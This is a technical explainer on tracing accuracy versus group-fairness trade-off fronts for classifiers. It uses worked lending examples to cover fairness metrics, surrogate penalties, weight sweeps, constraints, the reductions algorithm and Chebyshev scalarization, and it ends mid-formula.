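# Training classifiers along the trade-off between accuracy and group fairness

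## Accuracy, group parity and the front between them

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, usually trained so that its predictions match recorded outcomes as often as possible. When the cases are people, the classifier may treat one demographic group much better than another. Engineers can counter this by training it to minimize the difference between groups as well as prediction error. They choose how much the difference counts relative to error by setting a preference weight, λ, with a larger λ giving fairness more weight. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so engineers commonly train the same classifier many times with different weights, or train one flexible model that accepts any weight after training. Each weight gives a classifier with its own accuracy and degree of group parity, and the best of these classifiers, when plotted, form a utility–fairness front. Utility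 means how well the classifier does its task, usually measured by accuracy and sometimes by profit or another measure.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Its classifier gives each applicant a score that estimates their chance of repayment, and approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, say 0.5. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B according to a sensitive attribute, a recorded characteristic such as sex or race. In each group, 100 people apply, of whom 50 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. These shares, 0.5 and 0.3, are the base rates. The classifier approves 50 people in group A, of whom 40 would repay, and 25 in group B, of whom 18 would.

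| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (approved, out of all applicants) | 50/100 = 0.50 | 25/100 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate (approved, out of those who would repay) | 40/50 = 0.80 | 18/30 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate (approved, out of those who would default) | 10/50 = 0.20 | 7/70 = 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bank is right about 80 people in group A and 81 in group B, so its accuracy is 161/200, or 0.805.

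Each row of the table corresponds to a different measure of disparity, which is the size of the difference between groups. Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, Ŷ = 1 means the applicant is approved, and G is the applicant's group.

- Demographic parity holds when both groups receive approvals at the same rate. The gap is |P(Ŷ=1 | G=A) − P(Ŷ=1 | G=B)|, here 0.25.
- Equal opportunity holds when people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. The gap is |P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=A) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=B)|, here 0.20.
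- Equalized odds holds when the true positive rates match and the false positive rates match as well. It involves two gaps, here 0.20 and 0.10.

People combine those last two gaps into one number in different ways. The open-source library Fairlearn takes the larger, which gives 0.20. *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) averages their sizes, which would give 0.15. The toolkit AIF360 offers an average that keeps the signs, so opposite differences cancel. If the bank approved 28 of the 70 defaulters in group B, the false positive rate there would be 0.20 above group A's, while the true positive rate would stay 0.20 below. The signed average would then be zero, which AIF360's documentation describes as equality of odds, while Fairlearn would still report 0.20. Published equalized odds figures are therefore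 directly comparable only if they were calculated with the same formula.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) thought demographic parity was a poor measure of fairness, so they introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A bank can satisfy demographic parity by lending to qualified borrowers in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. This can happen unintentionally when the bank has little data on one of the groups.

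Hiding the sensitive attribute from the classifier does not remove the disparity, because other features carry much of the same information. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, tried this on Adult, a set of census records for predicting who has a high income. Logistic regression had a demographic parity gap of 0.189 with gender among the inputs and 0.184 without it.

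### Why parity can cost accuracy

Suppose the bank had a perfect predictor that approves exactly the people who will repay. It approves half of group A and 30 percent of group B, so its demographic parity gap is 0.2, the difference in base rates. To close the gap, the bank has to make mistakes on purpose. It can turn down 20 good borrowers in group A, approve 20 people in group B who will default, or do ten of each. Each option produces 20 errors among 200 applicants, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.90.

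Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in base rates. If a classifier approves a share s of a group in which a share b would repay, it must be wrong about at least |s − b| of that group, since every surplus or missing approval is an error. Demographic parity requires the same s for both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the two error rates therefore add up to at least |s − 0.5| + |s − 0.3|, which is never below 0.2. If the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is the average of the two, so it is at least 0.10.

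The overall loss of accuracy depends on group sizes. Kamiran and Calders (2011) had already shown in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* that, for a perfect predictor, the accuracy lost equals the disparity removed times the smaller group's share of the population. With two equal groups and a disparity of 0.2, this gives the 0.10 above. If group B made up only a tenth of the applicants, the loss would be 0.02. It would be this small only because all the errors would fall on group B, where one person in five would get the wrong decision.

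Real predictors already make errors, which loosens the bound. The bank's classifier has error rates of 0.20 and 0.19, which add up to more than 0.2, so the theorem does not rule out parity at the current accuracy. How much accuracy the bank loses in reaching parity depends on which decisions it reverses. If it reverses decisions at random within a group, a second formula from Kamiran and Calders gives the expected loss as (2 × accuracy − 1) times the loss for a perfect predictor, which here is 0.61 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.076. Reversing the least certain decisions first loses less accuracy, at least at first, because some of those decisions were wrong.

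All of this concerned demographic parity. Under equal opportunity, the perfect predictor already has a gap of zero, because it approves every good borrower in both groups. Both of its equalized odds gaps are zero too. Whether there is a trade-off at all therefore depends on the fairness measure. Hardt and colleagues counted this in favor of their measures, arguing that a predictor that is always right can hardly be discriminatory, yet demographic parity would rule it out.

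With an imperfect predictor, equalized odds also lowers accuracy. A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same base rates, 50 and 30 percent, and a score that is equally informative about both groups. At a single threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 26.7 percent in the group with the higher base rate and 9.3 percent in the other. The classifier also misses 28.2 percent of the actual positives in the first group and 52.6 percent in the second. Separate thresholds can make these error rates equal, but overall accuracy then falls from 75.1 to 72.9 percent. In the group with the lower base rate, the share of positive predictions that are correct drops from 68.5 to 53.9 percent. A better predictor would reduce the loss of accuracy under equalized odds, but under demographic parity it would help only up to a point, because the base rates differ.

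The size of the trade-off depends partly on the data. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) imagine two towns, one where crime rates are the same in every racial group and one where they differ for historical reasons. Demographic parity should reduce accuracy more in the second town, so they argue against setting one disparity limit for every dataset. This reasoning depends on the recorded labels being correct. If past discrimination shaped the labels, some of the lost accuracy was not worth keeping.

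### Domination and the Pareto front

With two measures in play, most pairs of classifiers have no clear winner, but some do. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of classifiers that no available classifier dominates. Suppose the bank has five candidates, the first of them its current classifier:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Status |
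|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.805 | 0.25 | on the front |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.12 | on the front |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.18 | dominated by 2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.12 | dominated by 2 |
| 5 (denies everyone) | 0.60 | 0.00 | on the front |

Classifier 3 is worse than classifier 2 on both accuracy and disparity, and classifier 4 has the same disparity as classifier 2 but lower accuracy. The bank can therefore discard 3 and 4 without deciding how much accuracy a smaller disparity is worth, but it has to decide that to choose among 1, 2 and 5. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) connects the front to the legal duty to search for "less discriminatory alternatives", where a court asks whether a decision maker could have reached its goal with less inequality. A bank that used classifier 3 when classifier 2 was available would have trouble answering that question.

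Whether a classifier is on the front depends on which other classifiers it is compared with. A sixth classifier with accuracy 0.79 and a gap of 0.10 would remove classifier 2 from the front. Theorists therefore also define an ideal front over every model of some type, trained or not. Taufiq and colleagues write it as a function that maps each accuracy level ψ to the smallest disparity that any model in the class can reach with accuracy of at least ψ. Five trained classifiers only roughly approximate that curve, and measuring them on a limited sample adds further error.

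Classifier 5 denies everyone and so treats the groups identically. Selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are all zero for both groups, so every gap defined above is zero. Approving everyone also removes the gaps, as does tossing a coin for each applicant, because the toss depends on neither the group nor the outcome. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observe that a fully random classifier is perfectly fair by almost every measure. Zero disparity is therefore always achievable, but classifiers that achieve it differ in accuracy. If a share p of applicants would repay and the bank approves a random share q, accuracy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), a formula that Žliobaitė (2015) uses as a baseline in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*. With p = 0.4, a fair coin scores 0.50, approving everyone 0.40 and denying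 everyone 0.60. Denying everyone is then the zero-disparity end of the front unless another classifier with no disparity is more accurate. Such a classifier may not exist, since Tang and colleagues note that full equalized odds may leave only a trivial classifier.

Mixing a classifier with a trivial one can also reduce disparity without any skill. The bank could follow classifier 1 for a random 48 percent of its applicants and deny the rest. Its gap would fall to 0.12 and its accuracy to about 0.70, matching classifier 4. A low disparity figure is thus weak evidence that a method has learned to treat groups alike. Žliobaitė showed a similar effect on the Adult data by moving a single threshold for both sexes from 0 to 1. Near either extreme, almost everyone gets the same decision, so the disparity shrinks towards zero even though the model and its ranking of people have not changed.

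The experiment by Kamishima and colleagues seems to have ended close to a classifier that predicts the same outcome for everyone. They added a fairness penalty to the training objective and raised its weight. Without the penalty, accuracy was 0.851 and the demographic parity gap was 0.189. A weight of 5 gave 0.842 and 0.143, a weight of 15 gave 0.801 and 0.050, and a weight of 30 gave 0.769 and 0.010. By their description of the data, about 24 percent of the people had a high income, so a classifier that always predicts "low" would have an accuracy of about 0.76. At the largest weight, the model had nearly eliminated the gap but was hardly more accurate than that classifier.

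### From penalties to fronts

Engineers can intervene at three points. They can change the data, for instance by relabeling, reweighting or resampling the training examples until the groups have equal rates of positive labels. They can change training by adding a penalty for disparity or a limit on it. Or they can keep the trained model and change the decisions by adjusting its output or setting a different threshold for each group.

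Work on the second option began in the early 2010s with penalties like the one Kamishima's group used, and limits on disparity followed. With either approach, the engineer chose the weight or limit first and got one classifier. Kamiran and Calders had already called the task "a multi-objective optimization problem" in 2011. They defined domination much as above, except that they kept the sign of the disparity, so a classifier favoring the formerly disadvantaged group could still be optimal. But few people tried to compute the front itself until about 2020. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, objected that fixing the fairness level beforehand requires decision makers to know what level is sensible, which varies with the measure and the dataset. They proposed computing the whole front first and choosing afterwards. When they ran an older method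 over a range of limits for comparison, 70 to 80 percent of the classifiers it produced were dominated. Wei and Niethammer, working on neural networks at about the same time, pointed out that the earlier penalties already amounted to a weighted sum of two objectives. Rerunning such a method with several weights therefore traced part of a front.

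## Adding a fairness penalty and varying its weight

To trace a front with a penalty, engineers first need a loss for prediction errors. They mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If a borrower repays, a score of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30. Taufiq and colleagues write the whole objective as

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × disparity loss.

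The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with λ = 0, which gives the ordinary classifier, until the total loss stops falling.
2. Measure the model's accuracy and disparity on test data.
3. Increase λ, train a new model and measure it in the same way. Repeat for as many weights as the budget allows.
4. Discard every model that another one dominates. The remaining models approximate the front.

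Wei and Niethammer recommend repeating the sweep over several random train-test splits and pooling the results. With 20 weights and ten splits, this would give 200 candidates.

The disparity in step 2 is the actual gap between the groups' decisions. The disparity loss in the training objective only substitutes for that gap, and much of the research on penalties concerns how well it does so.

### Why training needs a surrogate

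Gradient descent changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, so it needs a loss that responds to slight changes. The true disparity usually does not, because it is computed by counting scores above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, raising an applicant's score from 0.41 to 0.42 leaves the count unchanged, while raising it from 0.499 to 0.501 increases the count by one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

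Training uses a surrogate loss instead, a smooth stand-in for the count. The simplest one is the gap between the groups' mean scores. It can be zero while the decisions are very unequal, as four applicants per group are enough to show:

| | Scores | Mean score | Approved at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 |
| Group B | 0.95, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 of 4 |

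The surrogate is 0 but the true demographic parity gap is 0.5, because one very high score in group B offsets the low scores of the three people rejected. If the bank lowers every score by 0.1, it approves nobody in group A and still approves one person in group B, so the true gap becomes 0.25 in the opposite direction. The mean scores remain equal.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, proved that this second problem affects every surrogate that replaces the decision with the raw score. Adding a constant to all scores never changes such a surrogate, although it can change who gets approved. They also trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 examples from the Adult census data, with a limit on the surrogate. Tightening the limit barely changed the true disparity unless they also forced the model to be simple. They attribute this to a flexible model's ability to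 satisfy the limit by moving a few people's scores a long way, like the 0.95 above, while leaving nearly all decisions unchanged.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact formula for the error. Let d be a person's decision (1 or 0) and φ the smooth value that replaces it. Then

true gap − surrogate gap = (mean of d − φ in group A) − (mean of d − φ in group B).

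If φ has no upper or lower limit, one person far from the threshold can make this difference arbitrarily large. Keeping φ between 0 and 1 limits the error each person can contribute to 1.

One fix is to pass each score s through the sigmoid φ = 1/(1 + e^(−α(s − 0.5))) before averaging. A larger α makes the sigmoid steeper and closer to a yes-or-no decision. For the eight applicants above, the surrogate gap is 0.11 at α = 10, 0.42 at α = 50 and 0.49 at α = 100, compared with a true gap of 0.5.

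Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, turn this into a guarantee. Suppose every φ lies within γ of 0 or 1, on the same side as the decision, and the surrogate gap is at most ε. The true gap on the training data is then at most ε + 2γ, because each group's mean can be off by γ. They state a bound of ε + γ, which is slightly too small. If everyone in group A has φ = 0.9 and everyone in group B has φ = 0.1, the surrogate gap is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, so their bound is 0.9, but the true gap is 1. With either bound, the practical advice is to make the curve steep enough to push most values close to 0 or 1.

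Khatti and colleagues got better results with steeper curves (larger values of α). They checked whether steepness made training harder, since a steep curve is nearly flat away from the threshold and people there contribute almost no gradient, but they did not find this problem. Their own smoothed step function often did better than the sigmoid. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) proposes a hyperbolic tangent for the same purpose, and shows on a two-dimensional toy dataset that it follows the true disparity more closely than earlier surrogates.

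Alternatives to the raw score are not always better. Lohaus and colleagues examined a method that is meant to keep the disparity within a chosen limit by bounding it from above with one surrogate and from below with another. On their toy data, no classifier could satisfy both bounds unless the allowed disparity exceeded 1.13, which is more than the largest possible disparity of 1.

SearchFair uses a surrogate to steer training but chooses the penalty weight λ by measuring the true disparity. The surrogate keeps its sign, so raising λ continues to push against the initially favored group even after the disparity reaches zero. One group has the advantage at λ = 0, and the other usually has it at λ = 1. Under some technical conditions, the true disparity provably changes continuously between these two weights, so if the advantage switches groups, the disparity must be zero at some weight in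 between. SearchFair gets close to that weight by halving the interval ten times. On six datasets it reliably reached disparities near zero, which only one of the competing methods matched. On Adult, though, achieving demographic parity again produced a classifier that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

A loose surrogate does less damage in a sweep than in a single run that is supposed to guarantee fairness. The sweep records true disparity in step 2, so the engineer can see that a poor surrogate has produced dominated models if better ones are available. More elaborate surrogates do not always produce better models. When Taufiq and colleagues trained neural networks on four datasets, 14 percent of the results from a linear surrogate were clearly worse than the best achievable trade-off, compared with 33 percent for one based on the logarithm of the sigmoid.

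### Penalties that compare whole distributions

Two groups can have equal means and very different scores, so many penalties compare more than the mean. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, sort existing penalties into three families:

- Some match a statistic of the predictions across groups. The gap in mean scores belongs here, as does the same gap among people with positive labels, which targets equal opportunity.
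- Some align the groups' latent representations, the internal numbers that a neural network computes before its final output.
- Some reduce the statistical dependence between predictions and the sensitive attribute. Kamishima's penalty from 2012 is of this kind. So is adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict a person's group from what the classifier computes, and the classifier's loss falls when that prediction fails.

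Several of these penalties use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical scores and close to 0 for distant ones. The width σ determines what counts as distant. Two groups can be compared by averaging the kernel over all pairs within group A (W_A), all pairs within group B (W_B), and all pairs with one member from each (W_AB). If the groups have the same distribution of scores, all three averages are equal.

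The maximum mean discrepancy, an established kernel measure, combines them as W_A + W_B − 2W_AB. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty takes logarithms first:

D = log W_A + log W_B − 2 log W_AB.

For the eight applicants above and σ = 0.2, the averages are 0.852, 0.554 and 0.539. The squared maximum mean discrepancy is then 0.33 and the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty is 0.49, although the gap in means is zero. The kernel represents each group as a vector. The maximum mean discrepancy is the distance between the two vectors, while the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty depends only on the angle between them. Liu and colleagues argue that the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty is therefore less sensitive to differences of scale that have little to do with fairness.

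Their full objective is the sum of cross-entropy, λ times D, and a standard term that keeps the model's parameters small. They set σ from the median distance between data points and compute D on each mini-batch, the small random sample of examples used in one training step. A batch of n examples requires about n² comparisons, which is manageable at ordinary batch sizes.

They also prove that when both distributions are Gaussian, D is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of the difference between distributions. They take this as evidence that D gives a tighter bound on disparity. The inequality is weak evidence, because half the Kullback–Leibler divergence is also never larger than the full divergence, yet doubling λ would make the two penalties identical. Their experiments provide better evidence, since training with D gave the lowest demographic parity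 gap at most accuracy levels.

Each fairness penalty controls the measure it was designed for but may make another one worse. On the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, Liu and colleagues found that penalizing the gap in mean scores reduced the demographic parity gap from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points, while the equal opportunity gap rose from 8.4 to 20.2 points.

### Choosing weights and running the sweep

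A preference weight is meaningful only in relation to the two losses it balances. Kamishima's group needed a weight of 30 to nearly close the gap on Adult, whereas Liu and colleagues tested weights up to 0.1 on the same data and got their lowest disparity at 0.05. These weights differ by a factor of 600 because the penalties have different scales, so they don't show that one group gave fairness more priority than the other.

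Wei and Niethammer put the losses on a common scale before weighting them. They train once for accuracy alone and once for fairness alone, recording the smallest and largest values of the relevant loss across all mini-batches. They then subtract each loss's minimum and divide by its range, so both losses run from roughly 0 to 1. This makes a given weight more comparable between datasets, but it requires two extra training runs and depends on extreme values, which are noisy.

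Even with well-scaled losses, evenly spaced weights tend to give clumps of nearly identical models. Suppose the lowest prediction loss possible at disparity u is some constant plus 0.01/u, so that the last bits of disparity are the most expensive to remove. Minimizing 0.01/u + λu gives u = 0.1/√λ. Five weights between 0.1 and 10 then lead to these disparities:

| Spacing | Weights | Resulting disparities |
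|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.1, 2.6, 5.1, 7.5, 10 | 0.32, 0.06, 0.04, 0.04, 0.03 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1, 0.32, 1, 3.2, 10 | 0.32, 0.18, 0.10, 0.06, 0.03 |

When the weights are evenly spaced, four of the five models fall at one end of the front and no model lies between 0.06 and 0.32. Wei and Niethammer therefore space their weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. No fixed spacing works for every front, so an engineer may still have to add weights where a gap remains.

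A larger weight does not always reduce disparity. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight from 0.01 to 0.05, the demographic parity gap on the Adult dataset fell from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but doubling the weight to 0.1 made fairness much worse.

When one group is small, a mini-batch may contain too few of its members to estimate the fairness penalty reliably. The two racial groups in Adult have a ratio of 1 to 9.2, so the smaller one makes up about 10 percent of the data. A random batch of 32 people contains nobody from that group about 4 percent of the time, which leaves the group's mean score undefined. Equal opportunity is harder to estimate because it requires members of the smaller group who also have a positive label. If high incomes were equally common in both groups, about 45 percent of such batches would contain no such person. A typical batch has about three members of the smaller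 group, but a selection rate estimated from three people is nearly useless because the standard error is 0.25 when the true rate is 0.25. Larger batches help, as does drawing a fixed number of people from each group.

Randomness also comes from the starting parameters, the order of the examples and the split into training and test data. Liu and colleagues trained with ten different splits of COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with race as the sensitive attribute. Penalizing the gap in mean scores lowered average accuracy from 67.0 to 65.0 percent, but accuracy with the penalty had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across the splits. A sweep with only one run per weight could easily misrank the models on such data. Yao and colleagues trace part of the instability to unbounded surrogates, where a few extreme scores can dominate the penalty.

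Repetition takes a long time, however. Taufiq and colleagues trained 40 models per experiment at about 100 minutes each, or nearly 67 hours for one front. Five repetitions would take about two weeks on the same machine.

### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A bank may find it easier to say "the gap must not exceed 5 points" than to name a weight. The constrained form of the problem asks for the classifier with the least error among those with disparity at most ε. To connect it with the penalty method, mathematicians use the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

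L = error + λ × (disparity − ε).

For a fixed λ, the term −λε is the same for every classifier, so minimizing L is the same as minimizing error plus λ times disparity. If a classifier minimizes that sum and has disparity 0.12, then no classifier with disparity at most 0.12 is more accurate, because a more accurate one would have a lower sum. Minimizing the sum with any positive λ therefore solves the constrained problem for some limit.

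The bank's three undominated classifiers from the earlier example show how the two settings correspond. Classifier 1 has error 0.195 and disparity 0.25, classifier 2 has 0.22 and 0.12, and classifier 5, which denies everyone, has 0.40 and 0.

| Weight λ | Limit ε | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | 0.25 or more | Classifier 1 |
| 0.19 to 1.5 | From 0.12 to just under 0.25 | Classifier 2 |
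| Above 1.5 | Below 0.12 | Classifier 5 |

Switching from classifier 1 to classifier 2 adds 0.025 to the error and removes 0.13 of disparity, an increase in error of 0.19 per unit of disparity removed. Switching from 2 to 5 adds 0.18 to the error and removes 0.12 of disparity, or 1.5 per unit. The weight is the largest increase in error per unit that the bank is willing to accept. Some limits have no matching weight, because they select points on a front that do not minimize any weighted sum.

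Khatti and colleagues prefer limits because finding a suitable weight takes many training runs, and because they saw large weights reduce accuracy more than a limit did. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describes a sweep in which no penalty coefficient reached a target of 70 percent. Each one either violated the constraint or overshot it and lost accuracy. A method that adjusted the multiplier during training did reach the target. After each step it applies, in effect,

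λ ← max(0, λ + η × (disparity − ε)),

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while disparity is too high and falls once there is room to spare. With η = 0 it never moves, which is the ordinary fixed penalty.

Limiting disparity directly, instead of weighting a penalty, saves a lot of work for someone who needs one classifier at a known limit. Someone who wants a whole front still has to train once per limit, so the number of runs is about the same as with weights. But limits, unlike weights, have the same units as disparity, so evenly spaced limits cover the front reasonably evenly. If the limit applies to a surrogate, all the surrogate's problems remain.

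### The reductions algorithm

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer et al., 2018) shows how to limit disparity in a classifier's actual decisions without using a surrogate measure. The method converts the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes count more than others. Any learning method that accepts weighted examples can solve these problems, including decision trees, which have no gradients.

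For demographic parity, they require each group's selection rate to be within ε of the overall rate. This gives each group two constraints, an upper and a lower limit on its selection rate, each with its own multiplier. Subtracting the lower limit's multiplier from the upper limit's gives one number per group, which is positive if the classifier selects the group too often. In the bank's case, the selection rate is 0.50 for group A, 0.25 for group B and 0.375 overall, so group A's number should be positive and group B's negative.

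Suppose the numbers are 0.1 for group A and −0.1 for group B. The algorithm divides each by the group's share of applicants, here one half. (A further term, the sum of the two numbers, is zero here.) Approving someone in group A now adds 0.2 to the loss and approving someone in group B subtracts 0.2, while an ordinary mistake adds 1.

| Applicant | Cost of denying | Cost of approving | Training label | Example weight |
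|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 1 | 0.2 | Approve | 0.8 |
| A, would default | 0 | 1.2 | Deny | 1.2 |
| B, would repay | 1 | −0.2 | Approve | 1.2 |
| B, would default | 0 | 0.8 | Deny | 0.8 |

The training label is whichever decision costs less, and the example's weight is the difference between the two costs. At this surcharge, all labels stay as recorded and only the weights change. If the surcharge rose to 1.2, approving a good borrower in group A would cost 1.2 and denying them would cost 1, so the algorithm would relabel that person "deny" with a weight of 0.2.

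The algorithm repeats the following loop:

1. Compute the costs from the current multipliers and train a classifier on the relabeled, reweighted data. At the start all multipliers are equal and cancel out, so the first classifier is the ordinary one.
2. Measure how far this classifier's decisions violate each constraint.
3. Raise the multipliers of violated constraints and lower the others. The update is exponential, so a constraint that stays violated soon gets most of the weight, but the multipliers can never add up to more than a fixed bound B.
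4. Average all classifiers so far. Stop when neither a different classifier nor different multipliers could improve on the averages by more than a small tolerance ν.

The loop can be analyzed as a game in which one player picks classifiers to lower the Lagrangian and the other picks multipliers to raise it. Individual rounds may alternate between favoring one group and the other, but the average over rounds converges, and the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of constraints.

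"Averaging" here produces a randomized classifier, which draws one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant and follows its decision. Randomization can achieve trade-offs that no single classifier offers. If the bank limited the gap between groups to 0.06, its only qualifying classifier would be the one that denies everyone, which has an error of 0.40. Using classifier 2 for a random half of applicants and denying the rest gives a gap of 0.06 and an error of 0.31. But two identical applicants may then get different answers, which would be hard to justify to the one who was refused. The system must also keep every intermediate model to make predictions, which, as *FIFA* (2022) points out, is impractical for large neural networks.

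Agarwal and colleagues prove that the result is nearly as accurate as the best randomized classifier within the limits and violates the limits only slightly. The violation shrinks as B and the number of examples in each group grow. The proof assumes that step 1 finds the best possible classifier for the given costs, but real learning methods only approximate that classifier, usually by minimizing a surrogate for error.

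The algorithm uses ε to limit the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice ε. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, warns of this for the AIF360 version. The bank's current classifier has a gap of 0.25, yet it would pass with ε = 0.125.

Agarwal and colleagues also offer a simpler version, without the loop, for engineers who want a single deterministic classifier. With two groups and demographic parity, the increase in the penalty for one group determines the decrease for the other, so an engineer can try a range of increases, train one classifier for each and keep the best. This is again a sweep over weights, with the penalty applied to decisions through the example weights. It becomes impractical with more groups. With four groups and ten values per dimension, demographic parity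 requires a three-dimensional search over a thousand models, and equalized odds requires a six-dimensional search over a million.

They tested the full algorithm with logistic regression and boosted decision trees on Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and data on law students, with limits from 0.001 to 0.1. It removed much or all of the disparity with little loss of accuracy on most of the data, though the Dutch census was the main exception. It matched or dominated the older methods, within statistical uncertainty. Relabeling the training data in advance, as Kamiran and Calders had proposed, often gave dominated classifiers. Reweighting the data gave classifiers that were not dominated but still had substantial disparity. The grid version sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data, but it performed almost as well as the full algorithm on test data, so the extra complexity of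 randomization is hard to justify when there are only two groups.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tasks with more than two possible answers, where every combination of answer and group needs its own constraint. Its Lagrangian also shows how limits and weights are related. The best multipliers minimize an expression that includes ε times the sum of their absolute values, so a looser limit penalizes large multipliers more heavily and pulls them towards zero. Once the limit is loose enough for the most accurate classifier to meet it, all the multipliers can be zero, which is the λ = 0 end of the front.

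## Reaching points that a weighted sum misses

A sweep over λ can miss part of the front no matter how many weights the engineer tries. Suppose the bank has three new classifiers. The last three columns of the table give error plus λ times disparity, and the bank chooses the classifier with the lowest total.

| Classifier | Error | Disparity | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1/3 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
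|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.170 |

None of the three dominates another, so all of them are on the front. Switching from A to B raises the error by 0.04 and lowers the disparity by 0.08, so B has a lower total than A only if λ is above 0.5. Switching from B to C raises the error by 0.02 and lowers the disparity by 0.10, so B has a lower total than C only if λ is below 0.2. No λ meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects B. It selects A for every λ below 1/3 and C for every λ above it.

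On a plot of error against disparity, B lies on the worse side of the straight line from A to C. This part of the front is non-convex, or a "dent". The bank can reach points in a dent by limiting disparity. If it asks for the lowest error with disparity of at most 0.15, it gets B.

The bank can also beat B without training another classifier, by tossing a fair coin for each applicant and following A on heads and C on tails. The expected error is 0.13, halfway between A's and C's. The disparity is 0.11 if A and C favor the same group, and lower if they favor different groups. Both error and disparity are lower than B's. For any point in a dent, some mixture of the classifiers on either side does better, so dents matter only to someone who wants a single deterministic model. Where randomizing is acceptable, as in the reductions algorithm, a weighted sum can find all the classifiers needed for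 these mixtures.

If both training losses are convex functions of the model's parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped), the front plotted in those losses has no dents, and every point on it can be reached with some choice of weight, as Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues note in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022). Logistic regression with a suitable disparity loss meets this condition, but neural networks do not. Even for logistic regression, the guarantee covers only the losses, so a front plotted in accuracy and the actual gap in decisions between groups may still have dents.

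### The Chebyshev rule

Wei and Niethammer replace the weighted sum with the Chebyshev rule. Its ideal point combines the lowest achievable error with the lowest achievable disparity, though no single classifier has both. For A, B and C the ideal point is (0.10, 0.02). The engineer calculates how far each classifier falls short of the ideal on each measure, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and keeps the larger product. The best classifier is the one for which this product is smallest.

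Their standardization makes this easy to apply. Once both losses run from 0 to 1, the ideal point is (0, 0) and training minimizes

max{(1 − λ) × standardized prediction loss, λ × standardized disparity loss}.

Applying the same rescaling to the three classifiers gives the following scores at λ = 0.5:

| Classifier | Standardized error | Standardized disparity | Weighted sum | Chebyshev score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
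| A | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B has the worst weighted sum but the best Chebyshev score, and its Chebyshev score stays the best for any λ between 0.40 and 0.64. In theory, every point on a front, even one in a dent, has the best Chebyshev score for some weight.

The rule can also return a dominated classifier. B's score of 0.33 comes entirely from its error, so a fourth classifier with the same error and a lower disparity would only tie with B, and the rule could still pick B. The rule poses a practical difficulty as well, because the gradient comes only from the larger loss term and switches abruptly when the other term overtakes it.

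*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024), whose title uses another spelling of Chebyshev, removes the abrupt switch. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) puts its computing cost close to that of a weighted sum. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, use the same formula. If a and b are the two weighted shortfalls, the score is

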